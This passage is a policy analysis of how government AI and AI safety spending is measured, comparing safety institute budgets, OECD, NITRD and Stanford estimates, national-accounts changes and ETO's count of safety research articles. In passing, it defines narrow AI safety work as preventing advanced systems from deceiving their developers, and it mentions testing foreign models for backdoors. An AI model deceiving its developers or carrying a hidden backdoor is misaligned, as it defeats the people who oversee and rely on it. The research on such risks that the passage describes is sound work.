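These parts add up to €3.8 billion, including the €1 billion hoped for from other investors. The €500 million comes from the programmes behind the 2018 aim, so it probably counts towards that aim as well. If the Commission also uses it for InvestAI, the same money will appear in three headline figures. Readers could detect this only if each announcement listed the programme and year for every sum.

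### Safety institute budgets

Government AI safety institutes have far smaller budgets, usually from fewer sources. Their announced sums are still hard to compare because they come from different stages of the funding process and cover different periods.

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the American think tank CSIS, lists nine countries and the EU as the network's initial members. The table gives the sums for those with published plans, taken mainly from the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. These sums all date from 2024 or earlier, and current budgets may be quite different.

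| Institute | Sum | Period | Stage | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million or more | Start-up money, with yearly funding promised until 2030 | Announcement and multi-year promise | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |
| United States | At most $10 million | 2024/25 | Yearly allocation | Centre for Future Generations and Center for AI Policy, 2024 |
| European Union | €46.5 million | None given | Initial budget, moved from existing budgets | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |
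| Canada | C$50 million | Five years, 2024 to 2029 | Allocation in the federal budget | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |
| Singapore | S$50 million | None given | Set-up grant from 2022 | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |
| Japan and France | Undisclosed | None given | No budget announced | Center for AI Policy, 2024 |
| South Korea and Australia | Undisclosed | None given | Institutes still planned | Center for AI Policy, 2024 |

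The British entry is ambiguous even within one source. The Centre for Future Generations' summary table gives £100 million with "funding secured until 2030", which could mean that £100 million has to last until then, at about £17 million a year over six financial years. Its text describes more than £100 million of initial investment, plus a promise to keep yearly funding at the 2024/25 level. This second reading fits much better with the Mint column's £66 million a year, which is about four times the £17 million.

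Converting the sums to yearly amounts changes the ranking. The next table uses exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound (the earlier illustrative rate), $1.10 to the euro and $0.73 to the Canadian dollar. The British yearly amount comes from the Mint column, and Singapore's grant is assumed to last five years.

| Institute | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $130 million | $86 million |
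| European Union | $51 million | $51 million if it lasts one year; $10 million if it lasts five |
| Singapore | $37 million | $7 million |
| Canada | $37 million | $7 million |
| United States | $10 million | $10 million if it covers one year; $5 million if it covers two |

The United States ranks last by total amount but third by amount per year, assuming its $10 million covers one year, so the Center for AI Policy was fair to call its yearly figure middling.

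The gap between the EU and America depends heavily on the assumption that the EU's money would last five years. If the EU spent its €46.5 million in one year, its annual budget would be about five times America's. Spread over five years, the EU's money comes to $10.2 million a year, almost the same as America's $10 million. America would move ahead if the euro were worth $1.05 or if the EU's money had to last six years.

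Five years is a reasonable guess for an institution that the EU expects to keep, but the Centre for Future Generations describes the money as set-up funding, which an office would normally spend early, and expects more funding of unknown size to follow. Counting all the money in one year would overstate the office's normal annual budget if much of it went on one-off costs, while spreading it over five years would understate that budget if more money arrived in the second year. It would be better to show both figures and leave the EU's rank undecided.

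America's rank depends more on the period its own funding covers. The Center for AI Policy describes the $10 million as a maximum for "FY24/25". The American government names each financial year after a single calendar year, so the label could refer to one year or two. If it refers to two, the institute would receive at most $5 million a year and fall back to last place, regardless of the EU's figure.

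The figures also come from different stages, although the Center for AI Policy's title refers to what America "has committed to spend". Canada's C$50 million is a federal budget allocation, and the government still has to put the spending to parliament in yearly bills. Singapore's grant went to a centre for digital trust two years before the comparison, and the Centre for Future Generations did not know how much of it was left. The EU's sum was reallocated from existing budgets, so adding it to those budgets would count it twice. None of the figures shows what an institute paid out in a year, which would be the best measure of its size.

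The EU's office also enforces the EU's AI law, a task the other institutes do not have. Its budget may therefore fund less testing and research than the same sum elsewhere, and dividing the budget by five does not correct for that.

The Center for AI Policy also argued that America's safety budget is small for a country that invests so much in AI. It compared each institute's public budget with private AI investment in the same country. Private investment is a useful measure of how much industry an institute has to watch, but the comparison is a poor measure of a government's priorities because ministers do not decide how much private investors spend. It also leaves out what companies spend on the safety of their own models, which is probably highest where there are the most AI companies. Comparing each institute's budget with its own government's AI spending would measure priorities more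 directly, but someone would first have to find that spending in each government's accounts.

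## Estimating AI spending when budgets have no line for it

Few governments could look up their AI spending, because their accounts have no line for it. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* draws on a 2024 survey that all 27 EU countries answered. By December of that year, 24 had adopted an AI strategy, but only 12 had a dedicated budget with specific sums. The others paid for AI through individual ministries' projects or out of wider budgets for digital technology. Even a dedicated budget may leave out much AI spending, such as scan-reading software that a hospital buys with its ordinary funds.

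Statisticians have tried asking agencies to count their own AI projects, searching project descriptions for AI terms, and multiplying national spending totals by an estimated AI share. These methods can produce estimates for the same country that differ by a factor of several.

### How official classifications hide AI

Most countries define research by the OECD's Frascati Manual, last revised in 2015. An activity counts as research and development only if it meets five criteria:

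- **Novel:** it aims at new findings.
- **Creative:** it rests on original ideas that are not obvious.
- **Uncertain:** nobody can be sure of the result, the cost or the time it will take.
- **Systematic:** the people doing it plan it, budget for it and keep records.
- **Transferable or reproducible:** others could use the results or repeat the work.

Inventing a test for whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon would meet all five of the Frascati Manual's criteria for research and development. Running the same test on a tenth model probably would not, because the method is no longer new and its cost is predictable. Official research statistics may therefore leave out much of an AI safety institute's routine work.

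The manual also covers government research budgets, which officials sort by socio-economic objective, such as health, energy or defence. The European version of this classification has 14 objectives, and AI is not one of them. The UN separately classifies all government spending by function, using ten broad divisions. Most of these have a class for research, but none has a class for AI.

The table shows where some typical AI spending would probably end up.

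| Spending | Research? | Objective in research budgets | Function of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry grant for software that finds tumours | Yes | Health | Health |
| Research council grant to study how language models work inside | Yes | General advancement of knowledge | General public services (basic research) |
| University AI laboratory paid from the university's block grant | Yes | General advancement of knowledge | Education |
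| Army project on image recognition for drones | Yes | Defence | Defence |
| Technology ministry's development of new tests for AI models | Yes | Industrial production and technology | Economic affairs |
| Routine use of those tests | Probably not | None | Economic affairs |
| Tax office's subscription to a chatbot | No | None | General public services |

Budgets don't show AI spending separately because officials classify money by its purpose, and AI is a technique that serves many purposes. Adding AI as a fifteenth objective would not solve the problem, because a grant for tumour software would then belong under both health and AI, and officials would have to choose one or count the grant twice.

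The US research budget poses the same problem on a larger scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) put federal research funding at about $192.2 billion in fiscal year 2025. Most of it supports individual agencies' missions, so AI projects are scattered among work on medicine, weapons, farming and space.

### Asking agencies to count

The United States does have an official count of spending on AI research. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which co-ordinates computing research across the federal government, has published a yearly total for civilian agencies since the 2020 budget request. A presidential order on AI required a standard way of accounting for this spending.

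Agencies already sorted their computing research into categories such as large-scale data analysis and powerful computers. NITRD added a category for AI. It also asked agencies to report AI work they had filed under other categories, since a project on large datasets may depend on machine learning. The AI total therefore has a "core" part, from the AI category, and a "crosscut" part, from the others.

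Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* gives the sums for the 2025 budget request:

| | Core AI | AI in other categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | $309 million | $808 million | $1,117 million |
| All civilian agencies | $1,954 million | $1,361 million | $3,316 million |

Leaving out the crosscut would reduce the national total by 41% and the figure for the NIH, the main funder of medical research, by 72%. Most of the NIH's AI money supports medical work that uses AI, whereas the other agencies' money goes mainly to AI itself. The core figure might be the better denominator for comparing AI safety with research on AI methods, but measuring how widely the government uses AI in research requires the total.

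The count relies on agency staff, who know their own projects, including research in government laboratories that never appears in grant databases. NITRD's 2025 supplement also gives actual spending for 2023, enacted amounts for 2024 and requested amounts for 2025, so a reader can use later editions to check how much of a request was enacted and spent. The $3.3 billion is only the amount the president requested.

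But agencies report these figures themselves, using NITRD's published definitions to sort their spending into categories. Two agencies could read the same definition differently, and totals by agency and category do not show which projects each one included. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* also treats the 2020 request as a new baseline because the scope of AI was newly defined, so extending the series backwards with older figures would mix different scopes.

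Self-reporting is common in official statistics. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), for example, relies on agencies' own answers for its yearly survey of federal research, which dates back to 1951. But officials have had decades to settle what counts as research, and much less time to agree on what counts as AI.

Outsiders can examine one agency's AI spending, the NIH's, in more detail. The NIH has had its own funding category for AI and machine learning since the 2019 financial year, and its public database lists the awards in it. *National Institutes of Health–Funded Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research, 2019‐2023* used the database to study who receives the money. Anyone who doubts the NIH's figure in the NITRD count could start by comparing it with the awards listed there.

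### Reading project descriptions

The OECD's Fundstat project searches descriptions of government-funded research for AI. Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021) piloted the approach on 13 funding streams in *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*. They counted projects that develop AI tools and projects that use existing tools to make a new contribution to another field, such as medicine.

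The team needed a list of terms that would keep up with a fast-moving subject, and built it in six steps:

1. They combined AI terms from the NIH's index of medical subjects with a list from an earlier academic paper.
2. They fed the terms to word2vec, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.
3. They did the same for the words in AI journals and picked out those that closely matched terms already on the list.
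4. They removed words that were too ambiguous.
5. They repeated the search and the pruning on the funding agencies' own databases.
6. They divided the surviving terms into core terms, which almost always refer to AI, and non-core terms, which may refer to something else.

A common way to measure closeness in the third step is to treat each list of numbers as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A term missing from the original list can therefore be added if researchers use it in the same kinds of sentences as terms already on it.

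The rule requires one core term or two non-core ones, so a study of "neural networks" in mice would not count unless its summary contained another AI term. The whole budget of a cancer trial would count, even if the trial used machine learning for only one small part of its analysis.

Searches also miss some AI projects and wrongly include others, and these errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose an agency funds 1,000 projects at $1 million each, and 100 of them involve AI. A search finds 75 of the 100 and wrongly includes 15 others. The estimate is $90 million, close to the true $100 million, although the search has misclassified 40 projects. Such a search may be good enough for a national total, but it would be a poor starting point for picking out a small group of projects, such as those on safety.

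The 13 streams belong to the following funders:

| Place | Funding streams |
|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Research Council |
| Canada | Health research institutes; natural sciences and engineering council |
| France | National Research Agency |
| Japan | Medical research agency; grants-in-aid for scientific research |
| Netherlands | Dutch Research Council |
| Spain | National research plan |
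| United Kingdom | Research councils; Innovate UK |
| United States | NIH; National Science Foundation (NSF) |
| European Union | European Commission research programmes |

The total covers 13 funding streams. It does not include Germany's national funders or the American departments of defence and energy, so a country's figure depends on which of its agencies took part.

AI funding in these streams rose roughly seventeenfold, from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Some of this growth reflects better coverage, because several agencies had no data for the early years. The OECD also reports a series limited to the nine streams with data over a common period. Funding in that series rose about fourfold, from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. The annual growth rates are closer, at 17% for the larger series and 15% for the nine streams, so the change in coverage affected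 the growth rate less than the multiples might suggest. Neither series is adjusted for inflation, as the news service Science|Business noted in *EU, NIH, NSF are the world’s largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021).

The ranking of funders depends on the period too. Over the whole period, the NIH and the NSF, America's main funder of basic science, together supplied more than three-quarters of the AI funding that the OECD found. In 2019 they supplied $1.6 billion, about 44% of that year's total, according to *Fact of the Week* (2021) from ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. By then the European Commission had doubled its AI funding in a year and become the largest single funder.

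Agencies that run the OECD's code on confidential databases send back the number of projects that match. The OECD already used this arrangement for business data that national statistical offices hold. It keeps the matching rule the same everywhere, but the OECD would struggle to notice if an agency ran the code on an incomplete database.

#### Stanford's count of grants and contracts

Stanford HAI applies a similar idea to American grants and contracts. Its $20.4 billion estimate for the United States is a total for 12 years, which readers could easily mistake for a yearly figure.

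| Type of spending | 2013–2024 | 2024 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $15.9 billion | $5.05 billion |
| Contracts | $3.9 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Other transaction agreements, a more flexible kind of contract | $0.65 billion | $0.12 billion |
| Total | $20.4 billion | $5.9 billion |

The AI Index itself adds to this confusion. One of its highlights compares the cumulative $20.4 billion with $285.9 billion of private American investment in 2025 alone, which makes private investment look 14 times as large. It is nearly 50 times as large as public spending in 2024. The $3.7 billion for Europe is also cumulative, and about $1.25 billion of it dates from 2024.

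The contracts differ from the grants in purpose as well as size. The Department of Defense accounts for about 73% of spending on contracts and other transaction agreements over the 12 years, but only about 2% of grants in 2024. Adding contracts to the total therefore brings in a good deal of military AI, which the NITRD count excludes.

Two searches of similar records can produce very different totals. Stanford HAI's cumulative figures imply that all American federal agencies gave about $0.4 billion in AI grants in 2019. The OECD team found almost four times as much that year from the NIH and the NSF alone. The two searches used different lists of terms and databases. Stanford HAI also counts money only from the point at which AI first appears in a project's records, so it would leave out the early years of a long grant that turned to AI later. Readers cannot tell from the published totals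 how much each difference matters.

Stanford HAI's figures for AI grants rise nearly twelvefold between 2019 and 2024. Much of the growth is probably real, but as AI became fashionable, scientists also had more reason to mention it in applications for work they would have done anyway. A search of project descriptions cannot distinguish real growth from these added mentions of AI.

The OECD has since tried a method that relies less on vocabulary. In *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025) trained a machine-learning model on researchers' own judgements of which UN development goals their work served, then applied it to the project descriptions in Fundstat. Such a model could identify a project's purpose even if its summary lacked the expected words, but it would also reproduce any exaggeration in researchers' judgements of how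 useful their work was. Because one project can serve several goals, adding up the funding for each goal would count some money more than once.

### Multiplying totals by an AI share

Project descriptions cover only the spending that someone has described. They are little help with the pay of a health service's computing staff or a company's purchases of servers. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, avoid this problem by starting from the whole economy. Their paper sets out the formula behind the €257 billion estimate for the EU, in which each AI share is known as an intensity coefficient:

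AI investment = sum over all types of investment of (total invested × AI share)

German research and development gives a simple example. The paper's figures imply that Germany invested about €123 billion in 2023. AI accounted for 2.5% of German patents and 15.1% of German scientific publications, and the method uses the average of the two:

€123 billion × (2.5% + 15.1%) ÷ 2 = €10.8 billion

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of indicator. It would be €3.1 billion using patents alone and €18.6 billion using publications alone. On average, 14% of an EU country's publications across all subjects are counted as AI, so the definition of an AI publication must be very broad.

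The team repeats the calculation for ten types of investment in each country, in four groups.

| Group | Main source of the AI share | EU total, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | University places on courses with AI content, compared with the number of computing specialists | €105.3 billion |
| Data and equipment | AI patents compared with patents in information technology | €95.4 billion |
| Research and development | AI's share of patents and of publications | €33.4 billion |
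| Other intellectual property, such as brands and design | AI's share of all patents | €22.9 billion |

The €69 billion that the paper counts as public is a poor match for government-supported spending, because it covers everything in three industries: public administration and defence, education, and health and social work. It therefore includes private clinics and leaves out state-owned telecoms companies. The figures for equipment and research are also assigned to the organisation that makes the investment, so a company's AI software would count as private even if a government grant paid for it.

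About €48 billion of the public figure is the pay of computing specialists, calculated as their number times average labour costs times the AI share. Some of the rest involves guesswork, because not every country publishes the split between public and private investment. For German computer hardware, the estimate uses the average split from Austria and Sweden.

The method applies the same formula to all 27 countries, and anyone can repeat most of it from public data. It also includes private spending that no government database records. The OECD calls it experimental and hopes to produce estimates for 2024 and 2025.

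This kind of estimate is much less useful for holding a government to account. If Germany moved €1 billion from AI research to road research, the estimate would not change, because total research spending would be the same. If it spent an extra €1 billion on road research unrelated to AI, the estimate would rise by €88 million. A change in AI policy would affect the estimate only later, if researchers filed more AI patents or published more papers.

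### Whether patents track spending

Using patents to estimate AI spending requires two assumptions. The first is that buyers' spending matches the mix of products on sale, so that if 20% of software products include AI, about 20% of software spending goes on AI. The second is that patents reflect the products on sale. Together they imply that each percentage point in AI's share of patents corresponds to a percentage point in its share of spending. Fonteneau and colleagues accept that this may be wrong and that it has large implications for their results.

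Patents are a doubtful guide to AI spending. Some developers publish their code openly instead of patenting it, and patent rules and habits vary between countries. A country that buys its AI from abroad will have high spending and few patents. Patents are especially doubtful as a guide to public research, since universities and government laboratories often publish their findings for anyone to use.

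The assumption can fail badly for small countries. Lithuania's AI patents, for example, equalled 133% of its information technology patents, which was possible because the team defined the two groups separately. The formula therefore gives Lithuania €1.7 billion of investment in AI software, more than the €1.3 billion that the same figures imply it invested in all software.

Four AI patents and three information technology patents would also produce a share of 133%. If the counts were that small, one more information technology patent would have reduced Lithuania's estimated AI investment in data and equipment by a quarter, or about €700 million.

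Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents, so the formula puts their AI investment in hardware and software at zero. Yet it counts 57% of Romania's computing specialists, or thousands of people, as AI specialists because the country has many university places with AI content.

Ireland's estimate is too high because of its total for research and development, not its AI share. The paper's figures imply that Ireland and France each invested about €52 billion in research and development, although France has more than twelve times as many people. Multinational companies hold much of their intellectual property in Ireland, which inflates its national accounts. As a result, the formula gives €4.3 billion for AI research in Ireland, more than for France.

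Fonteneau and colleagues tested their results by combining the patent shares with other indicators. For data and equipment, for example, they averaged the patent share with the share of computing specialists who work on AI.

| | Main estimate | Alternative estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | €3.8 billion | €6.7 billion | +77% |
| Germany | €59.2 billion | €61.8 billion | +4% |
| France | €44.1 billion | €36.7 billion | −17% |
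| Netherlands | €24.3 billion | €19.5 billion | −20% |
| Lithuania | €3.9 billion | €2.5 billion | −36% |
| EU total | €257.0 billion | €241.6 billion | −6% |

They conclude that the results are similar enough for the main estimate to be meaningful. That is fair for the EU as a whole but overstates the similarity for some countries. The test was also weaker than it looks, because it left the figures for specialists' pay and research unchanged, and these make up just over half of the total. The rest fell by about 13%.

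The published range of €220 billion to €294 billion also understates the uncertainty. The team multiplied each AI share by one plus or minus its standard deviation across countries. AI's share of all patents, for example, averages 3.1% with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points, so it varies widely between countries. But multiplying by 1.023 or 0.977 moves the estimate by only 2.3%. If the team had first divided the standard deviation by the average, the estimate would have moved by about 75%. The range is therefore narrow for some types of investment more because the shares are small than because they are certain.

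Patent data also arrive late, so the estimates for 2023 use patent shares from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT set off a rush of spending on AI. The estimates show investment in data and equipment falling in 2023, largely because AI's share of patents had fallen, but actual spending may well have risen.

### Why the totals are so far apart

At the earlier illustrative rate of $1.10 to the euro, the OECD's €257 billion is nearly 80 times the $3.6 billion it found by searching project descriptions. Most of the gap arises because the two methods cover different spending. The next table removes the parts of the €257 billion that a search of public research grants could not find.

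| What remains | EU, 2023 |
|---|---|
| All AI investment | €257 billion |
| Public sector only | €69 billion |
| Without the pay of computing specialists | €21 billion |
| Research and development only | €5.4 billion |

The 11 streams outside America accounted for about $2 billion of the 2019 search total, and some of that came from Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain. The remaining gap is therefore at least threefold, over four years in which spending was probably growing.

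The United States allows a closer comparison, because several methods cover its public AI research.

| Method | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity coefficients, public sector research | 2023 | About $26 billion |
| Stanford HAI's search, federal grants | 2023 | $4.0 billion |
| NITRD's count, civilian agencies | 2025 request | $3.3 billion |
| OECD's search, NIH and NSF only | 2019 | $1.6 billion |

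The $26 billion is more than six times Stanford HAI's figure for grants in the same year, partly because it includes military research and research that universities and hospitals fund themselves. But $26 billion would be about 13% of the federal research budget, whereas the NITRD total is less than 2%. The true amount may be between the two, because agencies and searches both miss some projects. For government research, the lower figures are easier to defend because they come from actual projects and awards.

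Estimates that use coefficients can also differ widely. Fonteneau and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that put EU investment in AI at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion in 2020, short of the EU's goal of €20 billion a year. Their own figure for 2023 is at least 16 times as large, although they built on a framework from the same research centre. AI investment did not grow sixteenfold in three years, so growth alone cannot explain the difference.

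One compromise is to take the AI share from public grants instead of patents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, did this for China in 2019. It multiplied the finance ministry's figures for research spending by AI shares drawn from research funding programmes. These shares reflect decisions about public money, but the estimate would be too high if those programmes spent a larger share on AI than the rest of the budget did.

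### What the new national accounts may change

In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rules for measuring GDP. For the first time, the rules include AI as a type of intellectual property. The guidance that led to the change lists AI systems as a separate item within computer software and defines AI as a computer program that can emulate human "recognition, reasoning, communication, and prediction".

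Suppose a tax office builds its own system to detect fraud. It spends €4 million on programmers, €1 million on computing time and €3 million on assembling data to train the system. It also pays €0.5 million a year for fresh data. Accountants would record the €5 million for programmers and computing as investment in AI, the €3 million separately as investment in data, and the yearly payment as a running cost. A reader who looked only at the line for AI would see €5 million of the €8.5 million the office spent in the first year.

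The accounts usually value such systems at what they cost to make, plus a mark-up to approximate their market value. Fonteneau and colleagues expect this to produce conservative estimates, since a successful AI system may be worth far more than it cost. But cost is arguably the better measure of government effort.

The first national estimates should arrive by 2029 or 2030, although some countries may publish trial figures earlier. Statisticians are still considering how to measure AI in practice. For example, they will have to decide how much of a programmer's time to count as AI work when the programmer also maintains ordinary software.

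Even then, the accounts will record AI mainly as something an organisation owns. They should show how much governments invest in their own AI systems, but a subscription to a commercial chatbot would remain a running cost. An AI safety institute that tests other people's models may own very little AI, so most of its budget would stay among the ordinary costs of government. A satellite account could bring together related spending that is spread across the main accounts, but each country would have to decide whether to compile one and what to include.

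## Separating AI safety from other AI spending

Once a government has identified its AI spending, it still has to decide how much of it is for safety. Funders and researchers define AI safety differently, and the choice of definition can change the total more than threefold.

### Narrow, middle and broad definitions

A narrow definition covers work to prevent the most advanced systems from causing severe harm, for example by deceiving their developers or helping someone build a biological weapon. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar definition. It puts safety in a separate category from fairness and from work on whether models are truthful and reliable.

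A middle definition adds misuse, security and robustness (a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual or someone has tampered with them). Britain's AI Security Institute roughly fits this definition. It works on fraud and child sexual abuse images as well as weapons and cyber-attacks, but does not focus on bias.

A broad definition adds fairness, privacy and regulation. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a definition that is nearly that broad. ETO's *How we define AI safety* covers research on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. That includes research on biased hiring software as well as on dangerous models, but ETO leaves out most research on privacy and public policy.

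Suppose a government spends £10 million on each of eight activities.

| Activity | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying how language models work inside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing whether advanced models can carry out cyber-attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making driverless cars recognise damaged road signs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writing security standards for AI systems | Part | Yes | Yes |
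| Enforcing the EU's AI Act | Part | Part | Yes |
| Checking hiring software for bias | No | No | Yes |
| Training models on medical records without exposing patients' data | No | No | Yes |
| Using AI to detect intruders in computer networks | No | No | No |
| **Total** | £20–40 million | £40–50 million | £70 million |

The ranges reflect activities that only partly count as AI safety. For example, a narrow definition would include the AI Act's rules for the most capable models but not its rules for hiring software.

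All three definitions exclude the intruder detection because it uses AI as a tool against a danger that AI did not create. ETO similarly leaves out research that uses AI against problems "existing independently in other domains". This rule is harder to apply when the attackers also use AI, and Bengio and colleagues included defences against AI-enabled attacks in their list of safety research. One workable test is whether the project would still be needed if attackers had no AI. The hospital networks in the ministry's programme would still need protection, so that work would not count as AI safety, while a system designed to stop attacks by AI agents might.

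Research statistics would miss much of this spending under any of the definitions. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) explains that the first government safety institutes had three functions: research, standards, and co-operation between governments, industry and universities. In the example, standards, enforcement and routine bias checks make up £30 million of the £70 million, and little of that would count as research.

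### When an institute's mandate changes

Counting the whole budget of a country's safety institute as AI safety spending is the easiest shortcut, but it can be inaccurate because governments change what their institutes do, and sometimes rename them without changing much of their work.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a team on criminal misuse. Yet Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair said it had focused on security from the start. These statements can all be true if the institute had never spent much on bias.

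Some experts saw a bigger shift. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias through other schemes, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government was therefore still paying for work on bias, but outside the institute.

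The effect on a time series depends on what the series tracks. An institute might have a budget of £60 million in each of two successive years. In the first year, it spends £40 million on severe risks from advanced models, £15 million on other misuse and security, and £5 million on bias. In the second year, another part of the ministry takes over the bias work at the same cost, and the institute spends the freed £5 million on criminal misuse.

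| What the series counts | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's budget | £60 million | £60 million |
| All spending under the narrow definition | £40 million | £40 million |
| All spending under the middle definition | £55 million | £60 million |
| All spending under the broad definition | £60 million | £65 million |

The government is spending £5 million more on safety under two of the definitions, but the institute's budget does not show it.

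The American institute's mandate has changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists tasks that include testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, which would fit even a narrow definition of safety, and looking for backdoors in foreign models, which would fit a middle one. But the centre would also assess "the state of international AI competition" and defend American technology against foreign regulation, and neither task is safety work under any of the three definitions.

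Counting the centre's whole budget would therefore probably overstate American safety spending, but dropping the centre from the series would leave out what it spends on testing. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that the centre had continued to test advanced models as it did under the previous administration. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

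By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget was still $10 million a year. A data series based on its budget would be flat, one based on agencies with "safety" in their names would have dropped the centre in 2025, and one based on its number of published reports would show a collapse in 2026.

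The centre's parent agency, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the consortium had also dropped "safety" from its name and had changed its scope. But ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes six task groups, including ones on testing methods, chemical and biological security, and bias and other flaws in generative AI, and much of this work would still count as safety.

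A spending series would be more reliable if it tracked activities instead of institutions. When an institution's mandate changes, statisticians could also publish that year's figure under both the old and new mandates to show how much of the rise or fall in spending came from the new mandate.

### Work that improves both safety and capability

Much safety research also makes AI more useful. Alignment training, for example, teaches a model to act as its developers intend, which can make it less likely to help a criminal and better at following a customer's instructions. Alignment training accounts for a fifth of the safety papers in the LessWrong count.

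Suppose a government spends £100 million on AI research. Of this, £15 million serves only safety, £25 million serves both safety and capability, and £60 million has nothing to do with safety. Whether the government meets the one-third target that Bengio and colleagues proposed depends on how much of the £25 million it counts as safety spending.

| Treatment of joint work | Safety spending | Meets the one-third target? |
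|---|---|---|
| Count all of it | £40 million | Yes |
| Count none of it | £15 million | No |
| Count a stated share, here 40% | £25 million | No |

Counting all joint work is simple and gives an upper limit, but it rewards funders for adding a sentence about safety to every grant. It also leads to double counting if the government publishes a capabilities total on the same basis, because the two totals would be £40 million and £85 million out of a budget of £100 million.

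Counting none of it gives a lower limit that is harder to inflate, but leaves out some of the techniques developers rely on most to make models behave as intended. It also understates safety spending by governments that build safety into larger AI programmes instead of funding it separately.

A stated share avoids both problems if it is backed by evidence, such as staff hours or separate budget lines. Without evidence, a government can easily manipulate it. In the example, the government would meet the target by claiming that 74% of the joint work was for safety, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the right figure was 40%.

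It is hard to estimate how much of an organisation's work is AI safety, even for people with no target to meet. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how many people work on AI safety. Its author guessed what fraction of the staff at each non-technical organisation focused on safety, and acknowledged after a reader's comment that some guesses may have been too high.

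ETO instead asks whether safety is an article's main subject. Research on making AI generally more accurate does not count, even though accuracy can help with robustness. This test works for articles, but it could misclassify a lot of money when a single £20 million grant covers several kinds of work. Aid statisticians label a project's objectives as "principal" or "significant". This avoids splitting the project into fractions, but they must still decide how much of its money to count. Until funders keep better records, the most honest option for AI safety would be to publish the lower and upper limits together, which in the example would be £15 million and £40 million.

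### Georgetown's 2%

The best-known estimate of safety's share of AI research counts articles instead of money. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported a share of 5% for American authors and 1% for Chinese authors between 2017 and 2021. The Chinese figure is less certain because ETO includes only articles with an English title or abstract.

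ETO could not read every AI article, so it built a classifier. Staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to safety or not. They then wrote 83 simple rules, mostly searches for keywords and other patterns, to label those articles and 15,000 others automatically. They trained a statistical model on the automatic labels and compared its predictions with some of the labels staff had assigned by hand.

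According to ETO's *Documentation*, the model found 80% of the safety articles in this test, and 73% of the articles it flagged were about safety. But the staff had chosen articles that might relate to safety, including some from safety-related conferences and workshops. ETO's accuracy scores together imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety, and that the model wrongly flagged about 13% of the others.

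The model must make far fewer mistakes on AI research as a whole than on the test articles, or it would have put safety's share above 13%. Most AI articles are probably easier to rule out than the ones in the test. But the test does not show how many of the flagged articles in the full collection are about AI safety. Assuming the model finds 80% of all safety articles, safety's true share is about 1.8% if 73% of the flagged articles are about safety, and about 1% if only 40% are.

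ETO has since updated its count twice. *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, again around 2% of AI research. The latest update, for 2019 to 2024, doesn't give an overall share, but ETO's other figures allow a rough estimate. *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles in total. Safety's share would therefore be just under 3%.

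The three editions do not form a reliable series for individual countries.

| Period | Safety articles | American share | Articles with American authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | About 12,000 |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | About 13,500 |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 |

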